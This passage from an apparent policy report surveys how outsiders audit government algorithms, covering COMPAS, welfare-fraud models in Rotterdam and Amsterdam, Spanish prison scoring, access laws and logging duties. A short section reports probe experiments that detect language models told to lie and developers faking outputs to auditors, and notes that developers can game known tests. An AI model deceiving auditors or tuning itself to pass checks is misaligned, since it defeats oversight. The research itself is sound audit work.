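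Italy's Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, then considered the assignments themselves. In two 2019 rulings it held that judges must be able to review such an algorithm and that people must be able to learn how it works, including who designed it, what data it uses and how it sets priorities. In the second ruling it reasoned that a private company that provides software for public decisions has to accept the transparency that goes with them. The Spanish court did not have to decide whether a private supplier could keep its software secret, because the state owned BOSCO.

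Italian access law is also narrower because only people with a direct interest in a document have the right the union used. The union qualified because it represented affected teachers. A university researcher who was merely curious about the program might not have qualified.

### Which legal basis has succeeded most often

Access statutes have the best record in these cases. Courts in Italy and Spain relied on them to order the release of source code, while the French union lost because a more specific law applied in place of the general one. Due process claims have a mixed record. One opened the formula in Idaho, Loomis's failed, and the Houston teachers' claim went forward without giving them a right to the vendor's trade secrets. *Johnson* is the only case in which an outsider obtained code by asking a court to open material from a lawsuit. Rulings in the *Press-Enterprise* line have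 opened some agency hearings but no algorithms. This ranking is tentative because there are so few cases, and a different selection of countries could change it.

A requester who wins an order may also have to wait for the code. ProPublica could publish within days because the defense already had a copy, while Civio has to wait for the ministry, which opposed it for seven years, to release the code. Court records have an advantage over records sought under a public-records statute because the judge and the parties already have the document when an outsider asks for it.

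The statutes reach further because they cover decisions that never come before a judge and, in Spain, let anyone make a request. The general reasons for open courts also apply to software, and the Spanish judges used several of them, including public scrutiny of official power and confidence in official decisions. But the judges could apply those reasons to BOSCO because a legislature had already given the public a right to government information.

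## What outsiders have found with court files, records and code

A right of access is worth having only if the people who use it find problems that insiders missed or did not disclose. Civio found errors in BOSCO using two documents, without seeing the code. Five larger investigations, one of judges and four of risk scores, used different combinations of court files, records requests and inside access, so comparing them gives some idea of what each source can reveal.

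### Judges' shareholdings

In 2021 the Wall Street Journal used court records to audit the courts. Since 1974, federal law has barred judges from hearing a case if they, their spouse or their minor children have a financial interest in one of the parties, "however small." The Journal compared the forms on which judges disclose their investments with court dockets to see how often judges had heard cases involving companies they partly owned.

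Anyone could request federal judges' forms, but they were not online and sometimes took years to arrive. The government also destroys them after six years, according to Free Law Project (2021), a nonprofit that publishes court data and had built a searchable database from roughly 250,000 pages of the forms. One of the Journal's reporters told the Hillman Foundation that the investigation began with the news that all federal judges' forms would be searchable for the first time.

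According to Free Law Project's *Cracking the courts with data*, the two organizations copied judges' dockets from district court websites and used software to match them with the forms. This produced long lists of possible conflicts, and three journalists then reviewed thousands of them in PACER.

The ABA Journal's *131 federal judges oversaw cases involving companies* reports that, of about 700 judges whose forms the reporters reviewed for 2010 through 2018, 131 had heard a total of 685 cases involving companies in which they or their families owned stock. One Texas judge, Rodney Gilstrap, had 138 such cases. He said he had thought he could keep cases that required little or no action from him, and cases where a trust created for his wife held the stock. Legal ethics experts disagreed with him on both points. Other judges blamed their clerks, or said the courts' conflict-screening software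 had missed matches because company names were misspelled.

The courts had adopted that software after a 2006 Washington Post investigation, according to Northeastern Global News' *Federal judges’ financial conflicts add to mistrust of the judicial system*. The Center for Public Integrity later found 26 conflicts in three years of forms from 255 appeals court judges. Outsiders have therefore checked the same rule at least three times, and each time they found violations that the courts' own safeguards had not prevented.

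The courts' administrative office replied that the 685 cases were less than 0.03 percent of the 2.5 million civil cases filed over the period, and blamed software flaws and human error. That percentage makes the problem look smaller than it was, because most civil cases could never have created such a conflict. A better test of the safeguards would be how often judges who owned stock in a party stepped aside.

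The files could not show whether owning stock affected the judges' rulings. About two-thirds of the 131 judges ruled in favor of their financial interests on contested motions, but large companies may win most such motions anyway. Testing for an effect would require comparing these rulings with similar ones by judges who owned no stock. The Journal's main finding did not depend on this, because the law forbids judges from hearing cases in which they have a stake, whatever their motives.

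Fifty-six of the judges said they would notify the parties in 329 lawsuits, which could lead to new judges and perhaps different rulings. The Courthouse Ethics and Transparency Act, signed in May 2022, required the judiciary to put judges' financial disclosure forms in an online database by set deadlines. Law360's *Judges' Financial Disclosures Missing In Big Business Courts* attributes the law to the Journal's investigation. It also describes delays in posting the forms, which the administrative office blamed on the time needed to review and certify them.

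### COMPAS and the county court files

Outsiders had no simple legal test for checking COMPAS, the program whose secrecy Eric Loomis challenged in Wisconsin. In 2016 ProPublica examined its scores in Broward County, Florida, which used them mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. The reporters chose the county partly because Florida has strong open-records laws.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters used a public-records request to the sheriff's office to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the scores of the 11,757 people assessed at the pretrial stage. To compare these predictions with what happened afterwards, they downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website, added jail and prison records, and matched everything by name and date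 of birth. When they checked a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75 percent of the matches were wrong.

COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. ProPublica treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The predictions were right about 61 percent of the time, with similar accuracy for black and white defendants, but the errors differed by race. Among people who were not rearrested, 45 percent of black defendants had received a higher-risk score, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. Among people who were rearrested, COMPAS had rated 48 percent of white defendants as low risk, compared with 28 percent of black defendants.

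Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, rejected the charge of racial bias and proposed testing instead whether a higher-risk score means the same thing for both groups. The program did fairly well by that test. In ProPublica's own figures, 63 percent of the black defendants with higher-risk scores and 59 percent of the white defendants with such scores were rearrested. Both sides had calculated correctly from the same records, but they disagreed about which people to count. ProPublica calculated how many of the people who were not rearrested had received higher-risk scores, while Northpointe calculated how many of the people with higher-risk scores were not rearrested.

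### Why the two measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that a program generally cannot pass both tests when one group has a higher rearrest rate than the other. Her proof rests on an equation that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group who are rearrested. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people not rearrested whom the program flags anyway. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who are rearrested. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of rearrested people whom the program fails to flag. If two groups have the same PPV but different p, they must also differ in FPR, FNR or both.

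A made-up example shows why. Suppose police later rearrest 510 of 1,000 black defendants and 390 of 1,000 white defendants, which is close to the rates in the Broward data. A program flags 60 percent of the people rearrested in each group, or 306 black and 234 white defendants. Suppose also that 60 percent of its flags are right in each group, as Northpointe's test would require. It must then flag 510 black and 390 white defendants in total, so 204 and 156 of the flags are wrong. The program therefore wrongly flags 42 percent of the 490 black defendants who were not rearrested and 26 percent of the 610 white defendants who were not.

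Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, had proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. The only exceptions are when the program predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same underlying rate. Scores can come close to satisfying every test only when the situation is close to one of those exceptions. The result holds for any method of producing the scores, whether by human judges or software.

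An auditor therefore has to choose a measure and defend the choice. The earlier housing example, in which 90 percent of the flags on single parents were wrong, used Northpointe's measure. ProPublica's measure matters more if the main harm is to innocent people. Chouldechova showed that a program can pass Northpointe's test and still lead to harsher treatment of one group if officials penalize people with high scores. More access would not have settled this dispute, because both sides already had the numbers.

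### Errors that others found in ProPublica's work

ProPublica put its dataset online, and it became perhaps the most widely used one in research on fair algorithms. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in it. The reporters had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had not reoffended, so the two-year dataset contained 998 reoffenders who should have been excluded. Removing them cut the reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent and changed how often a high score proved right, but had little effect on the error rates behind ProPublica's main finding. An outsider like Barenstein could not have checked this if ProPublica had worked under a confidentiality agreement.

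A second criticism concerned the secret formula. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, Northpointe gave the reporters the basics of its formula shortly before publication but kept the specific calculations private. The reporters used a statistical model to try to work these out from the results. They estimated that black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white ones to get a higher score, even after allowing for age, gender, past crimes and later offending.

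Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, argued that this attempt had mishandled age. Northpointe's documentation described a formula in which each extra year of age changes the score by the same amount. If so, the lowest scores at each age would fall along a straight line. Rudin and colleagues plotted them and got a curve, steepest among the young. After subtracting their estimate of the age effect, they no longer found clear evidence that the score depended on race. They also found that predicting from age alone would be as unfair, by ProPublica's measure, as COMPAS.

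Their reconstruction is also uncertain because they had none of the 22 items on work, education and drug use, out of the 137 that COMPAS draws on. They also found people with long criminal records and low scores, but could not tell whether these were typing errors, calculation errors or correct results. Northpointe could have resolved both problems from its own files. The court records showed that COMPAS made different mistakes about black and white defendants, but not what in the program caused them.

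The county's records also cover arrests, not crimes. If police arrest one group more readily for the same behavior, the program looks more accurate about that group than it is.

### A Spanish risk table in 250 rulings

Civio faced the opposite problem with the Table of Risk Variables, a tool dating from 1993 that Spanish prisons use when deciding on temporary leave. The formula was available, but the results were not. The tool scores a prisoner on ten factors, including nationality, drug dependency, past offenses and the distance from the prison to where they would stay, and combines the scores into a percentage. A result of 40 percent or more counts as high risk.

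For *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025), Civio's journalists checked the formula and its weights against a printed book in the prison service's library. Because the formula was fixed, this amounted to having the program. They found that the table gives a foreigner from outside the European Union with no ties to Spain the maximum risk score, even if the prisoner has the lowest possible score on everything else. The original study examined nearly 1,500 prisoners, of whom only 83 were in that category and only 62 were women. Civio also compared the scores with who absconded and found that the table was right between 53 and 70 percent of the time, depending on the level of risk.

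The book could not show how much weight anyone gave the score, so Civio read 274 rulings from 2024 in Spain's public database of judgments. Of these, 250, from 19 provincial courts, referred to the table. In 206 the judges based their decision on the score, and in 37 they used it to overrule the prison's treatment board, the panel of staff who assess each request. Only a close reading showed that judges sometimes gave a prisoner's foreign nationality and high score as two separate reasons for refusing leave, although the nationality had produced the score.

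These rulings are a skewed sample because they come only from cases that reached a provincial court, and most board decisions never do. The prison service told Civio that the score is just one tool and that the staff's overall assessment is decisive. A prison educator who attends board meetings said that staff often use the score to make a decision they have already made look scientific. The rulings show that judges take the score seriously, but they don't establish how the boards use it.

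To fill this gap, Civio used Spain's transparency law to ask how often boards granted leave at each level of risk, and how often nationality was the only factor behind a high score. The interior ministry replied that it could not produce statistics from the table. After Civio complained to the Transparency Council, the ministry supplied totals for Spaniards and foreigners, but did not separate foreigners with ties to Spain from those without. So nobody outside the prison service knows how many people were denied leave because of the nationality factor. As of early 2025 the service was not reforming the table, and Miguel Clemente, the psychologist who led its development, told Civio he knew of no update since.

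### Inside Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, gained much deeper access to a program than ProPublica or Civio had. Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model, built with the consulting firm Accenture, to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. Each year the city investigated the highest-scoring recipients, about 1,000 on average. Investigators could visit people's homes, and small errors led to benefit cuts or large repayment demands.

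*Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how the journalists obtained code, a trained model and training data from Rotterdam. The city answered their first records request with the source code that built the model, a list of its inputs, performance reports and a handbook for its data scientists. Over the following year it also handed over the trained model. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) adds that the city did this when it faced possible court action. Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each input instead. The code behind the charts contained the real records, without names. The city said this should not have happened and asked the journalists to delete the data, which they had decided to keep until after publication.

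Because the team had the model, it could run experiments. It made two copies of the training data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. Since nothing else differed, any change in a person's score came from gender. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be placed in the high-risk group. The Netherlands Court of Audit had pointed to fluency in Dutch as an input that could lead to unwanted discrimination. The team measured its effect by changing all the inputs on language skills together, which made people with poor Dutch about 2.2 times as likely to be placed in the high-risk group as people with good Dutch.

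In a comparison of real groups, parents were overrepresented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7, but the factor fell to 1.09 when the team changed only whether someone had a child. Most of the gap therefore came from other traits parents tend to share, such as having been in a relationship. The team could not have confidently separated the effect of having a child from the effect of those traits using only records of the scores. Rudin and colleagues had the same difficulty with COMPAS.

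The code and the training data revealed other faults. Age was by far the most important input, and being young raised the score. Yet the training data included only 52 people under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative set, so the model had little evidence for the high scores it gave young people. The code also included a script for checking whether the model flagged certain groups too often, but the city confirmed it had not used it. The team learned from the performance reports that the model was only 50 percent better at finding fraud than random selection.

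The team still could not determine how often the model was wrong about women or migrants, because they never learned which people in the data had committed fraud. Some groups with high scores may have broken the rules more often. The data also came from past investigations, some prompted by anonymous tips or aimed at particular neighborhoods. About half the people in it had broken a rule, compared with 21 percent in a random sample of recipients. Braun and colleagues repeated their tests on artificial data and mostly got similar results, but they had only the last version of a model that the city retrained every year.

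Rotterdam accepted the overall findings of bias and said its own tests had also indicated bias. It had stopped using the model in mid-2021, before the investigation appeared in March 2023, so the journalists' work did not cause it to stop. The journalists gave the public a full account of the system six years after the city started using it, as The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023) points out. The city was designing a replacement at the time and declined to share the details.

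### Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot

Amsterdam was developing a similar tool, called Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications for investigation. When Lighthouse Reports made a records request in 2023, the city immediately handed over the code, the models and extensive documentation. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, officials were confident that they had built a fair system. They had hired consultants, asked welfare recipients for their views and chosen a type of model that is fairly easy to interpret, with only 15 inputs.

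The journalists wanted the outcome data they had lacked in Rotterdam, but European data protection law barred the city from sharing individual records. Instead, the journalists wrote tests, and city officials ran them on the real records and returned only totals. For each of eight demographic characteristics, the totals showed how many people the model had correctly flagged, wrongly flagged, correctly not flagged and wrongly not flagged.

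The figures in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* show the COMPAS dispute recurring within one city. The first version of the model wrongly flagged 17.7 percent of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 percent of all Dutch applicants, so it looked biased against foreigners. But 40 percent of the Dutch applicants it flagged were flagged wrongly, compared with 33 percent of the non-Dutch, so by Northpointe's kind of test it was harder on Dutch applicants. Amsterdam chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

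The city then adjusted the training data to correct the bias by nationality, and most of the gap disappeared in tests on past applications. In its entry for the pilot in the Dutch algorithm register, the City of Amsterdam stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and was better than staff at identifying which applications to investigate.

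From June to August 2023, the city tried the model on live applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. The model was meant to reduce the number of investigations, but it mostly rose, and the share that found a real problem barely changed. In late November 2023, the city announced that it would shelve the pilot. An auditor who had read only the register, or even tested the model on past cases, would probably have approved it.

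Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that this arrangement depended on trust, because the city could have returned false numbers. The journalists saw no sign that it had, and the results largely matched confidential internal reports. However, the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results when it reran the analysis. No one could compare the model with caseworkers either, because the pilot had completely replaced their screening.

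### When files were enough and when outsiders needed the model

Teams with more access to a system did not always find out more about it. The Rotterdam team had the code, the model and the training data, yet could not calculate the kind of error rates that ProPublica calculated without any access to the program it studied. ProPublica could do this because public court records show what happened to defendants after they were scored. No public record shows whether a welfare recipient broke the rules, so only the agency can supply that information, as Amsterdam did. Outside audits that rely on public files should therefore work best where court records show the outcome, as with bail or sentencing, and worst for benefits.

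Outsiders usually needed the model itself to find out why a program treats people differently. ProPublica and Rudin and colleagues tried to do this for COMPAS using scores and court records, but disagreed about race. In Rotterdam, changing one fact at a time gave a direct answer. Programs simple enough to write down are the exception. Civio used a book to work out how the prison table affects foreigners. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes a spreadsheet and short script that more than a hundred Dutch municipalities used over two decades to score benefit recipients. After obtaining them, the journalists could reconstruct the calculations, which counted working as a taxi driver as a sign of possible fraud.

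These findings had uneven consequences. The judges' case led to letters to litigants and a new statute within about eight months, probably because anyone could see that the judges had broken the law. The COMPAS study had its clearest effect on research. Both Dutch cities had stopped using their models before the journalists published. Spanish prisons kept using the table.

All five investigations are also successes that someone chose to pursue and publish. Lighthouse Reports and its partners made more than 100 records requests in a dozen countries. They built the series around Rotterdam because it was the only one of the dozens of cities they contacted that would share its code, and even there they got the training data by accident. Amsterdam opened its files because it expected to look good. Agencies that refuse may be hiding worse systems or may just have stricter lawyers.

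Journalists also have little reason to publish an audit that finds nothing wrong. ProPublica's review of earlier research mentions one such result, a 2016 study of about 34,000 federal offenders, which found that black offenders had higher average risk scores but concluded that bias was not the cause. One of its two authors worked for the federal courts' administrative office and so did not need a right of outside access to get the data. A fair estimate of how often outside audits uncover serious faults would require a sample of systems that were not chosen for being easy to obtain or likely to be faulty.

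## How much access an audit needs

Court procedure requires written records, but an agency's software can score thousands of claims without leaving similar ones, and the agency may replace the software before anyone asks how it worked. A right to records is therefore enough for an audit only if the agency has recorded what the auditor wants to know.

### What documents leave out

When an agency buys software, most of what it knows about the product comes from the vendor. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied how much vendors are willing to write down in the GovAI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions that a coalition of American state and local governments asks AI vendors to complete. The researchers interviewed 19 people from vendors and public agencies, and scored 39 completed forms on a three-point scale for how much relevant information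 each contained.

Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting the top score. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that its data had been "collected with proprietary methods." Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a way to measure performance. Other vendors gave a figure without describing the test behind it, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing." No vendor reported results on a publicly available dataset, which outsiders could have used to repeat the test.

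Some vendors treated the form as advertising. Others worried that competitors would see it, and one complained that "everything's FOIAed." A public right to documents may therefore lead vendors to put less in them. Vendors might answer more fully if only vetted auditors could read the form, but many build their products on another company's model and don't know what data went into it. The forms are also voluntary, so a law requiring specific test results could probably obtain more information.

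An agency's internal files can have similar gaps. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines Avola, a program that helps caseworkers in a Dutch municipality decide who qualifies for welfare. Avola applies rules taken from welfare law, so documents ought to explain it better than they would a machine-learning model. The municipality's public algorithm register lists the program's data sources, legal basis and complaints procedure. It also records that the municipality assessed Avola's effects on data protection and fundamental rights, but it doesn't include the findings.

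De Troya and colleagues asked eight people from the municipality, ombudsmen's offices and civil-society groups for their views, and most of them helped map how Avola is governed. The civil-society participants could not tell from the register when the assessments had taken place or whether they still applied to the version of Avola in use.

The municipality let the researchers read the fundamental-rights assessment. Asked how the municipality measured errors, staff had written that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it." Nobody was tracking error rates. The assessment also mentioned legal tests before launch but didn't describe them. De Troya and colleagues concluded that even a successful records request might leave a campaign group or an ombudsman without the evidence to bring a case.

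The vendor may have done better tests that the assessment omitted. The study did not find that Avola had wrongly refused anyone, and its accounts of how claimants might lose benefits are hypothetical. But it shows that an agency can complete the required paperwork without learning how often its program is wrong.

### What decision records can show

With outcome data, an auditor can count results instead of relying on a description of the system. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) used such data to audit Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment service. The service's analysts search for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue, review the profiles it returns and send a shortlist to the employer. The audit covered about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. The records included the candidate's sex, age,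 country of origin and education, the job's sector, salary and hours, and how far the candidate got in the selection process.

Overall, women made up 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Galdón-Clavell then divided the shortlisting rate for women by the rate for men for different kinds of jobs. She treated a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination, following a benchmark from American employment guidelines.

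For jobs paying less than €15,000 a year, the ratio of women's to men's shortlisting rates was 1.01. For jobs paying between €15,000 and €24,000, analysts shortlisted 7.43 percent of women and 9.45 percent of men, a ratio of 0.786. The gap was slightly larger for full-time jobs, where they shortlisted 9.00 percent of women and 11.87 percent of men. Women had no such disadvantage for part-time jobs.

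An auditor who checked only the totals would have missed these differences. *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing medical risk models, points out that a clean audit result can mean that there is no disparity, that the auditor tested the wrong features, or that the group was too small for the test to detect anything. Small groups can also make a disparity hard to measure. Barcelona's data had only 285 records for non-binary candidates, and analysts shortlisted about 10 of them. That rate was less than a third of the men's, but Galdón-Clavell treats the finding as only indicative because the sample is small.

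Much of the information needed to explain the gaps was missing. The data did not include candidates' qualifications, skills or work experience, so the audit could not show whether the men on the shortlists were better qualified. Analysts kept no record of their search terms or of why they rejected people. Nobody recorded which candidates the platform had left out of its results, and the vendor did not disclose how the platform ranked candidates. About a quarter of the records lacked the candidate's gender. The service did not systematically collect employers' decisions, which makes the reassuring hiring totals less reliable.

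People aged 55 and over make up 15.6 percent of Barcelona's labor force, but none appeared in the data. Galdón-Clavell could not tell whether the service had failed to reach them, searches had excluded them or someone had removed them from the dataset. The audit found where women did worse but could not separate the effects of the platform, the analysts and the pool of candidates. Access to TalentClue's code might have explained the ranking, but it would not have recovered the search terms, which nobody had saved.

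### Why people the system did not flag matter

Suppose a fraud model scores 10,000 benefit claimants, 8,000 in group A and 2,000 in group B. It flags 400 people in group A and 200 in group B. Investigators check everyone it flags and find that a quarter of those flagged in each group committed fraud.

The model's flag rate, the share of claimants it flags, is 5 percent for group A (400 of 8,000) and 10 percent for group B (200 of 2,000). Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is 25 percent for both groups. An auditor could therefore report that the model flags group B at twice the rate, or that its flags are equally reliable for both groups.

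An honest claimant may care more about the wrongful-flag rate, the share of honest people the model flags, which was ProPublica's measure for COMPAS. The auditor knows that the model wrongly flagged 300 people in group A and 150 in group B. But to calculate the rate, the auditor has to divide by the number of honest people in each group, and nobody has investigated the 7,600 people in group A and 1,800 in group B whom the model did not flag. Suppose the true number of frauds is 200 in group A and 100 in group B:

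| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Flagged | 400 (5%) | 200 (10%) |
| Flagged and committed fraud | 100 | 50 |
| Flagged but honest | 300 | 150 |
| Precision | 25% | 25% |
| All who committed fraud (assumed) | 200 | 100 |
| All honest claimants | 7,800 | 1,900 |
| Wrongful-flag rate | 3.8% | 7.9% |

An honest person in group B is about twice as likely to face an investigation, even though the model's flags are equally precise.

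Without that assumption, the auditor can't calculate the exact rates, but the records set a minimum for each. If nobody outside the flagged group committed fraud, the rates would be 300 / 7,900, or 3.8 percent, and 150 / 1,950, or 7.7 percent. Any undetected fraud would raise them, but only slightly if fraud is rare.

The missing information matters much more for estimating how much fraud the model misses. If 100 people in group A committed fraud without being flagged, the model missed half the fraud in that group. If 900 did, the model missed 90 percent, yet the wrongful-flag rate would rise only to 4.3 percent.

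The agency could estimate the missing number by investigating a random sample of people the model did not flag. Under the assumption in the table, checking 760 of them in group A would find about 10 frauds on average, and checking 180 in group B would find about five. Counts this small give only a rough estimate, and the checks would burden people nobody suspects. But no level of access to the model would supply the missing number, as the Rotterdam team found.

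### What queries can and cannot show

Query access lets an auditor see how a program responds to cases that have not yet come up. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should always have at least this much access. Models that share training data, a training procedure or a design can still behave differently, so examining these alone can suggest problems but can't establish how the finished model behaves. They compare querying to crash-testing a car. Querying also exposes relatively little about how the model works, and an auditor can often reuse the same test on another system. Cen and Alur accept that queries cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, so some audits need more access.

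*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that querying a system alone leaves too much unexamined, first because of the number of possible inputs. If a program uses ten yes-or-no facts about a claimant, an auditor could try all 1,024 combinations. With 40 such facts there are more than a trillion, so the auditor has to guess which are worth testing and may miss rare failures.

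Queries also test the whole system at once, so they may not show which part caused an error. A developer who knows what the auditor will test can adjust the system's outputs for those tests without fixing the underlying fault. Methods that explain a decision by changing the inputs and observing the output can also misidentify the decision's cause. An auditor who changes only a claimant's gender, as in the Rotterdam investigation, can still learn how gender affects that model's score. Using queries to explain everything that contributed to a complex model's decision is much harder.

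An auditor with inside access can use the model's own calculations to search for small changes in the input that would make it fail, which is usually more efficient than trying inputs without guidance. The auditor can also look for information the model has inferred. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. Finding nothing in its internal values that distinguished conservative users from liberal ones would be stronger evidence against such tailoring than a set of sample conversations. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for examining internal values are still imperfect.

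They also want auditors to see documents, source code, training data and the developer's own test results. Auditors can use these to decide what to test. For example, if the people who supplied the training data were unrepresentative, auditors can look for biases this might have caused.

Most of the evidence for this argument comes from large neural networks that process images or text, so the argument applies less strongly to a short program with fixed rules.

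### Experiments on access, data and compute

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much audits gain from deeper access. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to audit other models. They varied how much of each model a probe could see, how much data it got from the model, and how large the probe was, which they used to measure computing power.

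At the lowest level of access, a probe received only the model's answer. At the next level, it received the numerical score behind the answer, or word probabilities for a language model. At higher levels, it received the values a neural network calculates between input and output, called hidden layers, starting with those nearest the output. The researchers ran each combination of access, data and probe size 64 times.

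The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small models on artificial data so that the gap varied widely, and gave the probes between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. Deeper access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for reasonably large probes, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries.

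This result makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, which the probe could already access. In the fraud example, the gap corresponds to the difference between the 5 and 10 percent flag rates, not to the wrongful-flag rate, which can't be calculated without also knowing who was honest.

The second task was to catch a developer who faked the model's responses. The researchers trained another 1,500 small models. For each query, they prepared the model's real response and a fake one, which was the model's response to a different input. They chose a fake that reversed the prediction but showed about the same level of confidence.

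Each probe's score is the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest response, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes that saw only the answer scored about 0.5, regardless of their size or number of queries. On average, access to the numerical score added 0.08, access to the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and access to the one nearest the input added 0.05. Access to the middle layer added almost nothing. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model.

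An auditor with only query access would face the same difficulty if an agency answered queries using something other than the real program. In Amsterdam, the journalists had to trust officials to run the tests honestly. Access to hidden layers would help, but even with all of them the average score was only about 0.7. The cryptographic commitments that Kroll and colleagues describe would protect more directly against such a substitution.

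In the third task, probes were trained to detect lies by four large language models. The models answered true-or-false questions, sometimes under instructions to deceive. On average, probes without access to hidden layers scored 0.90 after training on 3,000 transcripts. With access to one hidden layer, they scored 0.92 after only 100 transcripts and 0.98 after 3,000, and further layers added little.

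These probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not seen in training. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For probes that could see hidden layers, more training data usually made results on new kinds of lies slightly worse, perhaps because the probes had learned features specific to the original lies. Lie detection is less relevant to programs that only produce a score, but the results suggest that a method tested on one kind of misconduct may fail on another.

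Goyal and colleagues conclude that audit rules should set access, data and computing power together, according to what the auditor is trying to find out. They also suggest that an auditor could sometimes accept less access in return for more data. Their results support this for fairness gaps but not for detecting fakes, where no amount of data made up for seeing only the model's answers.

The first two tasks used models with just five inputs, and the researchers trained the probes on more than 1,000 other models for which they knew the right answer. A real auditor would rarely have such a set of models. The experiments also covered only part of what inside access can include, leaving out source code, model weights and training data.

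### Updates and human decisions

An auditor also needs to know which version of a system made the decisions. Suppose the agency in the fraud example lowered the score needed for a flag halfway through the year, when half of group B had applied. The group's 10 percent flag rate could be the average of 4 percent before the change and 16 percent after it. An auditor given only the current model would learn little about the earlier decisions.

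Results can change even when nobody records a change to the program. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. The overall shortlisting rate roughly halved over the same period, which would tend to shrink the gap, but the gap shrank by more than that, about four-fifths. An audit of 2017 alone would have found a much larger gap than an audit of 2022.

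The way an agency runs a model can also change the result of an audit. Computers round the numbers they calculate with, and operators can save memory and time by rounding more heavily. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, ran the same models on the same records under different settings. They used one language model to predict whether people were employed, and it selected 45 percent of people under a high-precision setting and 54 percent under a low-precision one. The difference between the selection rates for men and women fell from 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points. The researchers' limit was 5 points, so the model failed their test at high precision and passed it at low precision.

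This was unusual. In another test, all 204,204 of a smaller model's decisions stayed the same on three different processors under strict high-precision arithmetic. Every pass-or-fail result that did change was so close to the limit that a different sample could have changed it. Zhang and Chu do not claim that ordinary changes in precision often reverse an audit's conclusions. Still, recording the settings takes little effort and would let a later auditor repeat the test properly.

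Human decisions can be harder to reconstruct. According to the Dutch register, caseworkers make the final decision when they use Avola. A civil-society participant in the study by de Troya and colleagues pointed out that the register could not show the conditions in which they decide. Caseworkers might be short of time, or might follow the program's recommendation because they have to justify departing from it.

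Missing records of these choices can also distort the figures. Suppose caseworkers dismissed 50 of group B's 200 flags before any investigation, and all 50 people were honest. If the agency kept records of only the 150 investigated cases, an auditor would calculate a flag rate of 7.5 percent instead of 10 percent, and precision of 33 percent instead of 25 percent. The model would look more accurate than it was because the records would omit 50 mistakes that caseworkers had caught.

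### What a duty to keep records would add

Public-records laws generally don't require agencies to create records, so filling these gaps takes a separate duty to create them. The European Union's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to record events automatically while they operate. These logs must be kept for at least six months, according to *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes a tool for checking compliance with the Act. Galdón-Clavell notes that the deadline for high-risk systems to comply is now December 2, 2027.

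Many audits need logs to be kept for longer than six months. ProPublica's COMPAS study followed defendants for two years, and the Barcelona audit used five years of records. If an agency deleted its logs after six months, an auditor might never be able to compare a prediction with what happened later.

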